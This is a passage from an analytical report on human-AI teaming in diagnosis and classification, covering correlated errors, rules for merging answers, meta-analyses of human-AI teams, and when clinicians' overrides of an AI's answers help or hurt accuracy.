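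The researchers first translated all diagnoses into standard medical terms, so that two names for one disease counted as the same answer. Each diagnosis received points from every list it appeared on, equal to the weight of whoever made the list divided by the diagnosis's rank on it. Suppose the AI has a weight of 0.6 and the physician 0.5. If the AI lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, and the physician lists only a blood clot, then pneumonia gets 0.6 points and the clot gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The clot becomes the team's first choice, even though the physician has the lower weight. The researchers used a fifth of the cases to set the weights and measured accuracy on the rest.

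Adding one physician improved every model's results, though the best model gained the least. The AI's list lacked the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, usually in first place.

Merging all five models produced a first choice only about as accurate as the best model's alone, although the correct diagnosis appeared in the top five more often. Adding physicians to the five merged models improved the results again. Two models were more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than a model and a physician were. This matters in a task with so many possible answers, because correct diagnoses add up in the scoring while different wrong ones do not.

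The size of the benefit in a hospital is uncertain. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value and left out many simple ones, and the researchers regard the improvement they measured as an upper bound. The physicians also typed their diagnoses without treating anyone. A hospital would need a physician's time for every case, including those where the AI is already right.

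### A second AI as the rival

A second AI is usually much cheaper than a doctor and can read every scan. Before paying for a doctor's independent opinion, a hospital should therefore check whether a second AI would add as much.

The main argument for adding a doctor rather than a second AI model is that AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Adding a more accurate second model may therefore provide less new information than its accuracy suggests. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, likewise notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates what the team already knows.

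In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) measured how much errors overlapped on 1,400 photographs of the kind people submit as evidence in legal disputes, most of them AI-generated fakes. Four AI models all missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. If their errors had been independent, all four would have missed only about 9.9%. The 136 human participants were about as accurate as the best models, but tended to fail on different images.

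*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* compared the two kinds of partner on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Each human answer was the majority vote of three people. The table shows the study's correlations alongside those from the other two.

| Study | What the researchers correlated | Human and AI | Two AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Scores behind the answers | About 0.4 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
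| *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | Errors | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Tan and colleagues | Correct answers | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.66 to 0.84 |

The rows use different measures, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful. In all three, people were the more independent partner.

However, a more independent partner does not guarantee a more accurate team. In the safety tasks, always choosing the right answer when either party had it would have scored 78.1% to 79.1% with a model and the human vote, and 74.9% with two models. But when the researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and partners, the best selection rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better party alone. Even that result overstates the rules' accuracy, because the researchers picked the best rule using the same questions on which they measured its accuracy.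 The rules failed because neither side's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well enough.

Tan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was right on 65% of the images when it rated its confidence at 5 out of 7, but on only 29% when it rated it at 7. A log-odds rule that used these ratings uncorrected would give the AI the most weight where it was least reliable. A formula fitted to past cases could correct for this, as long as the pattern stayed the same in new cases.

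Another AI can be a better partner for a strong model than a person is. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which people and language models predicted how well new business ventures would do. Merging a human's predictions with a model's never beat the best model alone, even when the best human was paired with the best model. Only one pair did slightly better, and it consisted of two AI models.

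In forecasting, people and models may be too alike for merging their answers to help much. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that their errors were positively correlated, strongly so on one set of forecasting questions. The researchers tried to make the models more independent by prompting them to correct for typical human errors, argue against the human's reasoning or rely on different information. This removed the positive correlation in only one case, when models argued against the human's reasoning on one of the two datasets. The researchers conclude that developers would probably have to train models to be more independent.

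### What no fixed rule can guarantee

A hospital without past data could combine the doctor's and the AI's answers with a fixed formula that uses only their calibrated probabilities and involves no chance. For tasks with two possible answers, the theorem of Peng and colleagues, introduced earlier, shows that such a formula is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the less accurate party only if it always follows the same party, with two exceptions. The formula may depart from that party when either party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. When the party it follows gives exactly 50%, the formula may choose either answer, as long as it always chooses the same one.

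The proof constructs a situation in which any other rule fails. Take the rule that follows whichever party is more confident, and a ward with 64 patients:

| Patients | True condition | AI's probability of disease | Doctor's probability of disease | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Disease | 60% | 10% | No disease (wrong) |
| 4 | No disease | 60% | 0% | No disease (right) |
| 54 | No disease | 0% | 10% | No disease (right) |

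Both the AI and the doctor are calibrated. The AI gives ten patients a 60% chance of having the disease, and six of them have it. The doctor gives sixty patients a 10% chance, and six of them have it. The AI gets 60 of the 64 patients right, and the doctor gets 58. The rule also gets 58, because it follows the doctor on the six patients with the disease.

So far the rule has only matched the doctor, but it can do worse than both the doctor and the AI. Suppose there is a second kind of ward, where the doctor and the AI swap roles, so the doctor gets 60 patients right and the AI and the rule each get 58. If a hospital has two wards of the first kind and one of the second, the AI gets 178 of 192 patients right, the doctor 176 and the rule 174. Averaging the doctor's and the AI's probabilities would give the same answers as the rule.

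The general proof does the same for any rule that doesn't always follow the same party. Such a rule must reject each party's answer for at least one pair of probabilities. For each party, Peng and colleagues use such a pair to construct a ward where the rule is less accurate than the party it rejects and no more accurate than the other. When the wards are combined, the rule is less accurate than either party.

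The rule fails because calibration describes each party separately. The doctor's 10% is correct on average across his sixty patients, but all six of them to whom the AI gives 60% have the disease. If the hospital had recorded both probabilities and the true condition for past patients, it would have seen that the combination of 60% and 10% always meant disease. A rule based on those records would get all 192 patients right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the hospital would have fitted the rule to its own patients, with no guarantee that it works at other hospitals.

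The other way out is independence, but a hospital can't assume it when a doctor and an AI look at the same image.

The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the successful experiments. Yáñez and colleagues fitted their weights to past answers, and Steyvers and colleagues also learned the correlation from data. The photograph and diagnosis tasks had more than two possible answers, and Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to such tasks. The theorem also concerns only the number of correct answers. If the hospital measured the squared distance between the team's probability and the truth, the average of the two probabilities would never have a larger error than the worse party's probability.

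### A proposed threshold for error correlation

Since correlated errors make merging less useful, it would be convenient to know how much correlation is too much. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a threshold. They claim that a rule using both parties' answers and confidence can beat the better party if, and only if, the error correlation is below

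threshold ≈ e(min) × (a(low) − a(high) + a(high) × a(low)) / (e(human) × e(AI))

where a(high) and a(low) are the higher and lower accuracy, e(human) and e(AI) are the error rates, and e(min) is the smaller of the two. They explain that if the human and the AI are both 80% accurate, the team can gain only if the error correlation is below 0.8.

But the formula gives a different number for this case:

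0.2 × (0.8 − 0.8 + 0.64) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 3.2

A correlation can't be higher than 1, so a threshold of 3.2 excludes nothing. For two equally accurate parties, the formula gives an impossible threshold whenever they are more than about 62% accurate. With the AI at 90% and the doctor at 75%, the threshold is 2.1, but the correlation between their errors can't exceed 0.58. A footnote restricts the formula to parties who are barely better than chance. That avoids the impossible values, but then the formula can't support the claim about 80% accuracy and doesn't apply to most AI systems a hospital would consider using.

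The impossibility result also contradicts itself. The theorem states that every rule is strictly less accurate than the better party when the correlation is above the threshold, but it also states that a rule can always follow the better party, which makes that rule exactly as accurate.

A weaker version, that no rule can beat the better party above the threshold, would at least be consistent. But it conflicts with the formula from Steyvers and colleagues, which rests on a similar bell-curve model. For two equally accurate parties, that formula simplifies to

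s(team)² = 2 × s² / (1 + ρ)

This is larger than s² for every correlation below 1, but the gain becomes tiny as the correlation rises.

Guo and colleagues' data do support a general tendency. They analysed 4,000 human-AI pairs on the noisy photographs. Pairs below their threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs above it gained a statistically insignificant 0.3. Some of the pairs above the threshold may have gained while others lost, so an average close to zero doesn't show that gains were impossible.

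Together with the two accuracies, the error correlation does determine the human-only-correct share, and therefore the most that choosing between the two answers could add. With the AI at 90% and the doctor at 75%:

human-only-correct share ≈ 0.075 − 0.13 × error correlation

The error correlation does not determine how many of the cases that only the human gets right can be recovered by a merging rule. In a variant of the log-odds example with 1,000 scans, the 500 scans on which the doctor is 95% confident are all among the 800 on which the AI is 97.5% confident. The error correlation is then only about 0.12, and the doctor alone is right on 60 scans. Yet merging adds no correct answers, because the AI is more confident than the doctor on every scan and so the merged answer is always the AI's. If the doctor were instead certain about exactly those 60 scans, the accuracies and the correlation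 would be the same, but merging would add all 60.

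## What the pooled experiments found

In most experiments on human-AI teams, a person makes every decision with the AI's advice, like a doctor who reads every scan with the AI's answer on the screen and signs every report. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments, nearly all of this kind.

### Which experiments count

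To be included, an experiment had to measure how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. It also had to show how much the participants' scores varied. The researchers searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and followed citations to and from the papers they found. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met the criteria, and these reported 106 experiments. The experiments supplied 370 effect sizes because many of them had several conditions.

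Some experimenters had measured accuracy, others average error or quality. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into Hedges' g:

g ≈ (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If doctors using the AI get 85% of scans right on average, the AI alone gets 90%, and the standard deviation of the doctors' scores is 10 points, then g is −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the same gap would give a g of −1.0, so a pooled g doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points.

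Two conditions in one experiment often share a control group, so an unusually good control group would make both look worse. The researchers therefore used a three-level model to avoid counting an experiment with twenty conditions as twenty independent experiments. The model separates chance variation between participants, variation between effects within an experiment, and variation between experiments.

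### The result depends on who was better

The table shows the pooled values of g, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Effect sizes | Team compared with its better member | Team compared with the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |

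On average, people in both groups did better at the task with the AI's help than alone. But when the AI was better than the human, the team did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone.

The overall figure of −0.23 combines comparisons of the team with the AI alone and with the human alone. It is negative largely because the AI was better in two thirds of the effects. If the two groups had been equally large, averaging −0.54 (where the AI was better) and 0.46 (where the human was better) would have given an overall figure close to zero. For a hospital whose AI is more accurate than its doctors, the relevant figure is −0.54.

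When the human is the better member, the 0.46 and the other estimate in the bottom row both compare the team with the human alone. They differ only because of how the model pools the data, and when Vaccaro and colleagues analysed this group separately, both came to 0.39. People gained more from the AI when it was better than they were, but the team then had to beat the AI to outperform its better member.

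This comparison is exploratory because the researchers did not include it in the analysis plan they registered in advance. But the difference between the groups is so large that chance is very unlikely to explain it.

### Hotel reviews and birds

The experiments on fake hotel reviews and birds described earlier show the same pattern on a small scale. They used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was 73% accurate in each. With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% on the reviews, still below the AI's, and from 81% to 90% on the birds.

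Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Malone says only that this is "probably" true in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The meta-analysis did not measure how well people made this choice.

A rough calculation shows that the idea is plausible for these two tasks. Suppose people's errors were independent of the AI's, and consider only the cases where exactly one of them was right. To reach 69% overall accuracy on the hotel reviews, the team must have been right in about 60% of these cases, whereas always following the AI would have been right in 69% of them. To reach 90% overall on the birds, the team must have been right in about 86% of these cases, whereas people who always kept their own answer would have been right in only 61%. So people seem to have chosen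 between their own answer and the AI's much better on the birds.

But their higher average accuracy may not be the reason. Another possible reason is that the AI's answers are easier to check in some tasks than in others. Someone who sees the AI's label for a bird can look at the photograph again and see whether it fits, while a well-written fake review may contain nothing to check. There are too few tasks to separate the two explanations.

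### Almost no evidence about deferral

In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) records how each experiment in the same 74 papers worked. For 236 of the 370 effects, people saw the AI's output while deciding. For another 114, they first gave their own answer and could then revise it. All the experiments took place in a laboratory or online, and none in a real workplace.

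The three experiments that fixed the division of labour in advance supplied four effects. These average g = 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true average could be a moderate loss or a large gain. The experiments also have little in common:

- Physical therapists corrected the information about a patient that an AI used for its assessment. The AI alone was 87% accurate and the therapists alone 75%, but together they reached 93%.
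- People edited summaries written by an AI. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI alone and 5.8 for people who wrote the summaries themselves.
- An AI deferred some distorted photographs to people. This is the experiment by Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, in which the team beat the AI alone.

The meta-analysis contains one deferral experiment, so the −0.54 is a finding about advice and doesn't conflict with the gains that other researchers have found from deferral. The therapists are a useful exception because they were less accurate than the AI but still raised its accuracy by 6 points, by giving it better information without taking over the final answer.

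### A wide spread around the average

The individual results vary widely. In the comparison with the better member, an estimated 97.7% of the variation between measured effects (a statistic called I²) is due to real differences between them rather than chance in who took part.

Where the AI was better than the human, the true effects have an estimated variance of 1.25, or a standard deviation of about 1.1. A separate analysis of this group gives an average effect of −0.53. If the true effects follow a bell curve around that average, about a third of them are above zero. This estimate is rough because a few extreme experiments could have inflated the variance. Still, it suggests that a fair number of human-AI teams did beat a stronger AI working alone, and that the average result is a poor forecast for any particular hospital.

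About 80% of the variation in this group is between experiments, and 18% is between conditions of the same experiment. The choice of task, AI and participants therefore seems to matter more than the details that experimenters usually vary, such as whether the AI explains its answers. Across the whole collection, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a statistically significant difference to whether teams beat their better member.

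Teams did better at creating content, such as writing text or code, than at making decisions. They also did better in later years, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe as a potential sign of progress. Both patterns may partly reflect whether the human or the AI was better at the task.

| | Team compared with its better member | Team compared with the human alone | Team compared with the AI alone |
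|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| Published in 2020 | −0.56 | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| Published in 2021 | −0.47 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Published in 2022 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Published in 2023 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

When people created content, the team beat the AI alone by much more than it beat the human alone, which suggests that the human was usually the better of the two. For decisions, the reverse was true. Between 2021 and 2022, the team's gain over the human alone hardly changed, but its gain over the AI alone rose from −0.11 to 0.82. The AIs in the later experiments were apparently weaker relative to the people, which would make complementarity easier to achieve even if nobody had become better at building teams. The researchers analysed one feature at a time, so their results can't separate these explanations.

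Only 34 of the 370 effects come from content-creation tasks, and their average gain of 0.19 is not statistically different from zero. A company that wants to pair a writer with a strong language model can't rely on that average, because today's models write much better than the AI systems in these experiments.

The age of the AI systems is a problem for the whole analysis. The search for studies ended in June 2023, and many of the experiments used simple statistical models. In the experiments behind 65 of the effects, researchers made up the AI's answers instead of using a real system.

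### Is the comparison fair?

Comparing a team with the better of two measured scores could make the team look worse than it is. Suppose people and an AI are both exactly 75% accurate on a set of cases. The AI's score on those cases is known, but the human average comes from 50 people whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so it will typically be off by about 1.4 points. If the people average 76%, the team is compared with that score, but if they average 74%, the team is compared with the AI's 75%. On average, the comparison score is 0.6 points too high, so a team that is also 75% accurate would get a g of about −0.06.

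That is far too small to explain an effect of −0.54. The bias also disappears when the human and AI scores are clearly different, because chance then rarely changes which one is higher. It raises the score the team has to beat only when the human average is higher than the AI's. Where the AI was better, the score to beat is the AI's own. The bias could make the gain of 0.46 in the group where humans were better look slightly too small.

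The number of cases is a more serious concern. Some experiments used 500 images, but others used only 15, so that a single image changes the AI's accuracy by almost 7 percentage points. An AI that was more accurate than the humans on 15 images may not be more accurate in general. The statistical model does not account for this, because it weights each effect by how much the participants varied and not by the number of cases.

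The paper's reviewers raised other objections, which Nature Human Behaviour published in its *Peer Review Information*. One reviewer, commenting on an early version that covered only 25 papers, argued that either the human or the AI usually performs better on average, so combining them is unlikely to improve average performance. In the reviewer's view, hospitals and courts keep people involved to catch rare, serious errors rather than to raise the average. When an AI writes code, even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system.

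Accuracy counts all errors equally, so this is a fair criticism of what the experiments measured. If a doctor catches one fatal mistake by the AI but adds three harmless false alarms, the team is less accurate than the AI alone, although most patients would prefer the team. In response, the researchers recommended measures that include how much harm each kind of error does. But they could pool only what the experimenters had reported, which in many cases was a single figure for accuracy. The criticism also doesn't show that people catch the rare, serious errors. Testing that would require experiments with enough of those errors to count.

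The same reviewer noted that researchers tend to study tasks at which AI does well. This matters more for the overall figure of −0.23, which depends on how often the AI was better, than for the −0.54.

Publication bias is a smaller worry. Journals may prefer to publish successful teams, in which case the true average would be even lower than the reported one. The researchers found signs of this bias in the comparison with the human alone, so the 0.64 may be somewhat too high. They found none in the comparison with the better member. The average in that comparison also stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when they left out any one effect, experiment or paper.

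### Outcome feedback

Most participants in these experiments never found out which answers were right, so they couldn't learn when to trust the AI. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study had a single session with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the correct answer in at least some conditions, usually after every case.

Berger and colleagues compared the effects with and without feedback. The figures below are again g relative to the better member, with 95% credible intervals (the range where the true value probably lies).

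| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All effects | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Only effects with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

For AI systems that explained their answers, the difference between the two columns is large, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The researchers interpret this to mean that explanations help only if people can find out which kinds tend to come with wrong answers. Suppose an AI marks the part of a scan that influenced it most. A doctor who gets feedback could learn that the AI is often wrong when it marks the edge of the image. Without feedback, the mark may just make every answer look more convincing.

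The evidence for this is thin. Only 24 effects had both feedback and explanations, and the interval for their average includes zero. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. Berger and colleagues checked the features from the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the effects kept the same direction in all 12 models. That is reassuring, but studies can differ in several ways at once, which these checks could miss. The counts of effects with explanations also differ, with 172 in Berger and colleagues' analysis and 142 in the original.

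Feedback could also help without leading to complementarity. In three studies with data for each case, Berger and colleagues found that people gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful information about its performance. Someone who learns to accept all the AI's answers will eventually match the AI, which removes the loss of 0.54 but does not improve on the AI alone. To beat the AI, people have to learn which of its answers to reject. When Fügener, Grahl and colleagues let people hand photographs over to an AI, those who saw the correct answer every time got no better at choosing which ones to hand over.

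Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. A radiologist may learn about a missed cancer only years later, or never if the patient moves away.

### Later meta-analyses

Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the 2024 analysis in 2026 for generative AI only. AI agents did almost all the work, from finding papers to extracting the numbers, and a model from a different company re-checked samples. Almost none of the experiments were in the earlier analysis, but the results were similar.

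| | Mostly older AI (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with the human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team compared with its better member | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The second row for generative AI is based on only 54 experiments. Without 8 outliers, the figure is −0.20, so there is no good evidence that teams have become worse since 2024, and there is no sign that they have improved.

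People working with generative AI did much better than people working alone when the AI was stronger than the human, but not when the human was stronger. The paper gives this split only for the comparison with the human alone, so it doesn't update the −0.54, which remains the best estimate of how people advised by a stronger AI perform compared with that AI alone.

In the new analysis, teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, relative to their better member, than other teams did (p = 0.031). The 2024 analysis had suggested the same, but from only four effects. But the new analysis tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and its researchers warn that studies with divided work may differ in other ways. Divided work is also broader than deferral, since it includes, for example, an AI writing a draft and a person checking the facts.

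A single experiment's result can be far from the average. In the recent *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The paper estimates that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points on average, which would put the team at nearly 80%. It links this success to people who questioned the AI and checked its answers for errors. In many of the older experiments, people could only accept or reject a finished answer.

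The pooled evidence in medicine is still inconclusive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. Two of these measured diagnostic accuracy or the interpretation of results. Together they suggest that clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, which includes both large harm and large benefit. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using it did not always do better than the model.

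A larger analysis by Liu and colleagues covers 52 clinical studies of medical AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence.

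For fractures on CT scans, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pooled separate results for all three arrangements.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 89% | 92% |
| People without AI | 83% | 93% |
| People with AI | 88% | 93% |

With the AI's help, people found more fractures and performed about as well as the AI alone. But only three studies tested people with AI, and the three rows come from different sets of studies with different patients and readers, so a one-point difference between rows means very little.

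## Why people with the final say can lower a stronger AI's accuracy

A doctor who signs every report can reject any of the AI's answers, and sometimes should. In Paul Meehl's 1954 broken-leg case, a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer is right to overrule the formula, because the injury will almost certainly keep the man home and such accidents are too rare to appear in the records behind the formula.

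Few exceptions are as clear as a broken leg. A doctor who finds that a patient looks healthier than the scan suggests may have noticed something decisive or may just have a hunch. Someone who overrides the AI on every hunch will reject many correct answers.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, pooled 136 studies that compared human judgement with a formula or another fixed procedure. The people included doctors, psychologists and members of parole boards. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the people in 8, with little difference in the other 64. Yet in most of the studies, the people had all the formula's information and more. In one 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades. The formula used only an aptitude test score and school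 grades, while the counsellors also had other test results, an eight-page form about the student and a personal interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

So extra facts rarely make people more accurate than formulas. But these studies compared people with formulas and did not count how often people wrongly overruled a formula. To count that, researchers need to know what the person and the machine would each have answered alone, and what the person finally decided.

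### When overrides pay

In the outcome table for 100 scans, only the AI is right on 20 and only the doctor is right on 5. Suppose the doctor first forms his own opinion, then sees the AI's answer and chooses between the two. In a yes/no task they agree on the other 75 scans, so he has a choice to make only on these 25. If he keeps his own answer on one of the 5 scans that only he got right, he makes a correct override and the team gains a scan on the AI. If he keeps it on one of the 20 that only the AI got right, he makes a wrong override and the team loses one. Therefore:

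accuracy(team) = accuracy(AI) + share of correct overrides − share of wrong overrides

Campagner and colleagues prove that when the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person only chooses between their own answer and the AI's, the team is more accurate than either alone if and only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones.

The doctor can use the AI's advice to improve on his own accuracy and still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose that, where they disagree, he keeps 4 of his 5 right answers and gives up 10 of his 20 wrong ones. He then overrides the AI correctly 4 times and wrongly 10 times, so the team gets 84 scans right, compared with 75 for the doctor alone and 90 for the AI alone. To beat the AI with 4 correct overrides, he could make at most 3 wrong ones, so he would have to give up at least 17 of his 20 wrong answers.

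In general, looking only at cases where the two disagree, the team beats the AI if

P(keeps own answer | person right) / P(keeps own answer | person wrong) > AI-only-correct share / human-only-correct share

The right side is 20/5 here, so the doctor has to be more than four times as likely to insist when he is right as when he is wrong.

People also sometimes change an answer that they and the AI agreed on. In a yes/no task, this counts as an ordinary override, because the final answer differs from the AI's and one of the two answers must be right. A more general theorem by Campagner and colleagues includes these cases.

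### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues applied their condition to seven datasets. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table show how often clinicians kept their first answer when only the clinician or only the AI was right. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | AI | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Kept own answer when only the clinician was right | Kept own answer when only the AI was right |
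|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 202 of 223 | 238 of 284 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Simulated | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 71 of 83 | 102 of 173 |
| Bleeding, endoscopy | Simulated | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 410 of 485 | 649 of 1,025 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | Simulated | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 336 of 397 | 350 of 534 |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | Real | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 45 of 50 | 9 of 47 |
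| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 494 of 635 | 345 of 519 |
| Colorectal lesions | Real | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 954 of 1,494 | 251 of 1,078 |

In all four tasks where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the team did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, the clinicians were more accurate, and the team did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. On the spinal X-rays, though, the clinicians led by only three answers out of 288, and the team still gained more than 9 points.

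In 223 of the 1,548 knee scan readings (14%), the radiologist was right and the AI was wrong. The radiologists therefore had plenty of expertise that the AI lacked, and they kept 202 of those 223 right answers. But they also kept 238 of the 284 wrong answers that the AI could have corrected. Overriding the AI in these cases left the team 36 correct answers behind the AI alone. The team lost another 10 when radiologists changed answers on which they had agreed with the AI, so it finished 46 behind. The radiologists gave up 46 of the 284 wrong answers and would have had to give up at least 93 to beat the AI.

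Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians intervened too often in the four failures. In all four tasks, clinicians kept about 85% or more of their answers when only they were right, but they also kept between 59% and 84% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Campagner and colleagues instead interpret the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from intervening, so that they no longer correct its errors.

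The endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions deferred to the AI far more than the knee radiologists did. They kept 64% of their right answers but only 23% of their wrong ones. Their team succeeded because they deferred mostly when the AI was right.

The reason for the difference is unclear. All four failures involved simulated AI systems, whose mistakes may not look like those of a real one, while two of the three successes involved real AI. Seven tasks are too few to separate the effect of a simulated AI from the effect of a stronger one. The shortfall on small-bowel inflammation was only 21 answers out of 4,480, which could be chance. All the clinicians also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

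Some of the counts also don't match the studies' described sizes. Twelve radiologists reading 120 knee scans each would give 1,440 readings, but the count is 1,548. The 840 ECG readings are twice the 420 expected from 21 clinicians and 20 tracings, and there are 288 spinal readings where 84 would be expected. Repeated readings might explain part of this, but it's still somewhat unclear what the counts include.

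### Counting the same evidence twice

A large experiment in radiology shows in more detail how people go wrong when they weigh an AI's advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw the AI's probability for each finding, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers.

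The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

On average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and lowered it when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, but lowered the accuracy of those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

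To find out why, the researchers fitted a version of the log-odds rule to the radiologists' estimates:

log-odds(final estimate) = 0.88 × log-odds(own estimate) + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

The last term is how much the AI's prediction alone should raise or lower the log-odds. Someone who weighed two independent sources correctly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of that weight, and Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same tendency in how people update their beliefs after AI advice.

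The radiologists became less accurate because they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Automation neglect alone would not have caused this, since a radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 20%. The AI's prediction, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by four. The right estimate is 50% if that prediction is based on something the radiologist missed, but still 20% if it is based on the same shadow. According to the fitted formula, the radiologist will estimate about 30% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

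When the AI and the radiologist rely on the same evidence, this overlap can reverse what the AI's advice means. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and estimates a 60% chance of the finding, while the AI estimates 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, the AI's prediction looks like additional evidence of disease. But if the AI detected the same shadow and gave it less weight, the radiologist should lower the estimate. The researchers calculated that, in 22.5% of assessments, allowing for overlap reversed the direction in which the AI's prediction should have moved the radiologist's estimate. In those cases, the AI's help made radiologists less accurate.

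A low opinion of the AI doesn't seem to be the main reason. Before the experiment, the radiologists learned how well the AI had performed against other radiologists and saw its output for fifty example patients. Afterwards, only 16% of those surveyed thought it was inaccurate.

Better training might reduce both mistakes, but the experiment did not test this. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests another remedy, which is to train the AI on information that people don't already have. Such an AI could make a better partner even if it is slightly less accurate, because people would have less evidence to count twice.

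### Not knowing when one is wrong

The override condition requires people to insist on their own answer more often when they are right than when they are wrong, so they need some sense of which of their answers are wrong. In the photograph experiments by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, people's certainty on hard images was almost unrelated to their accuracy. People like this can't judge well when to override the AI, even if they are willing to use it.

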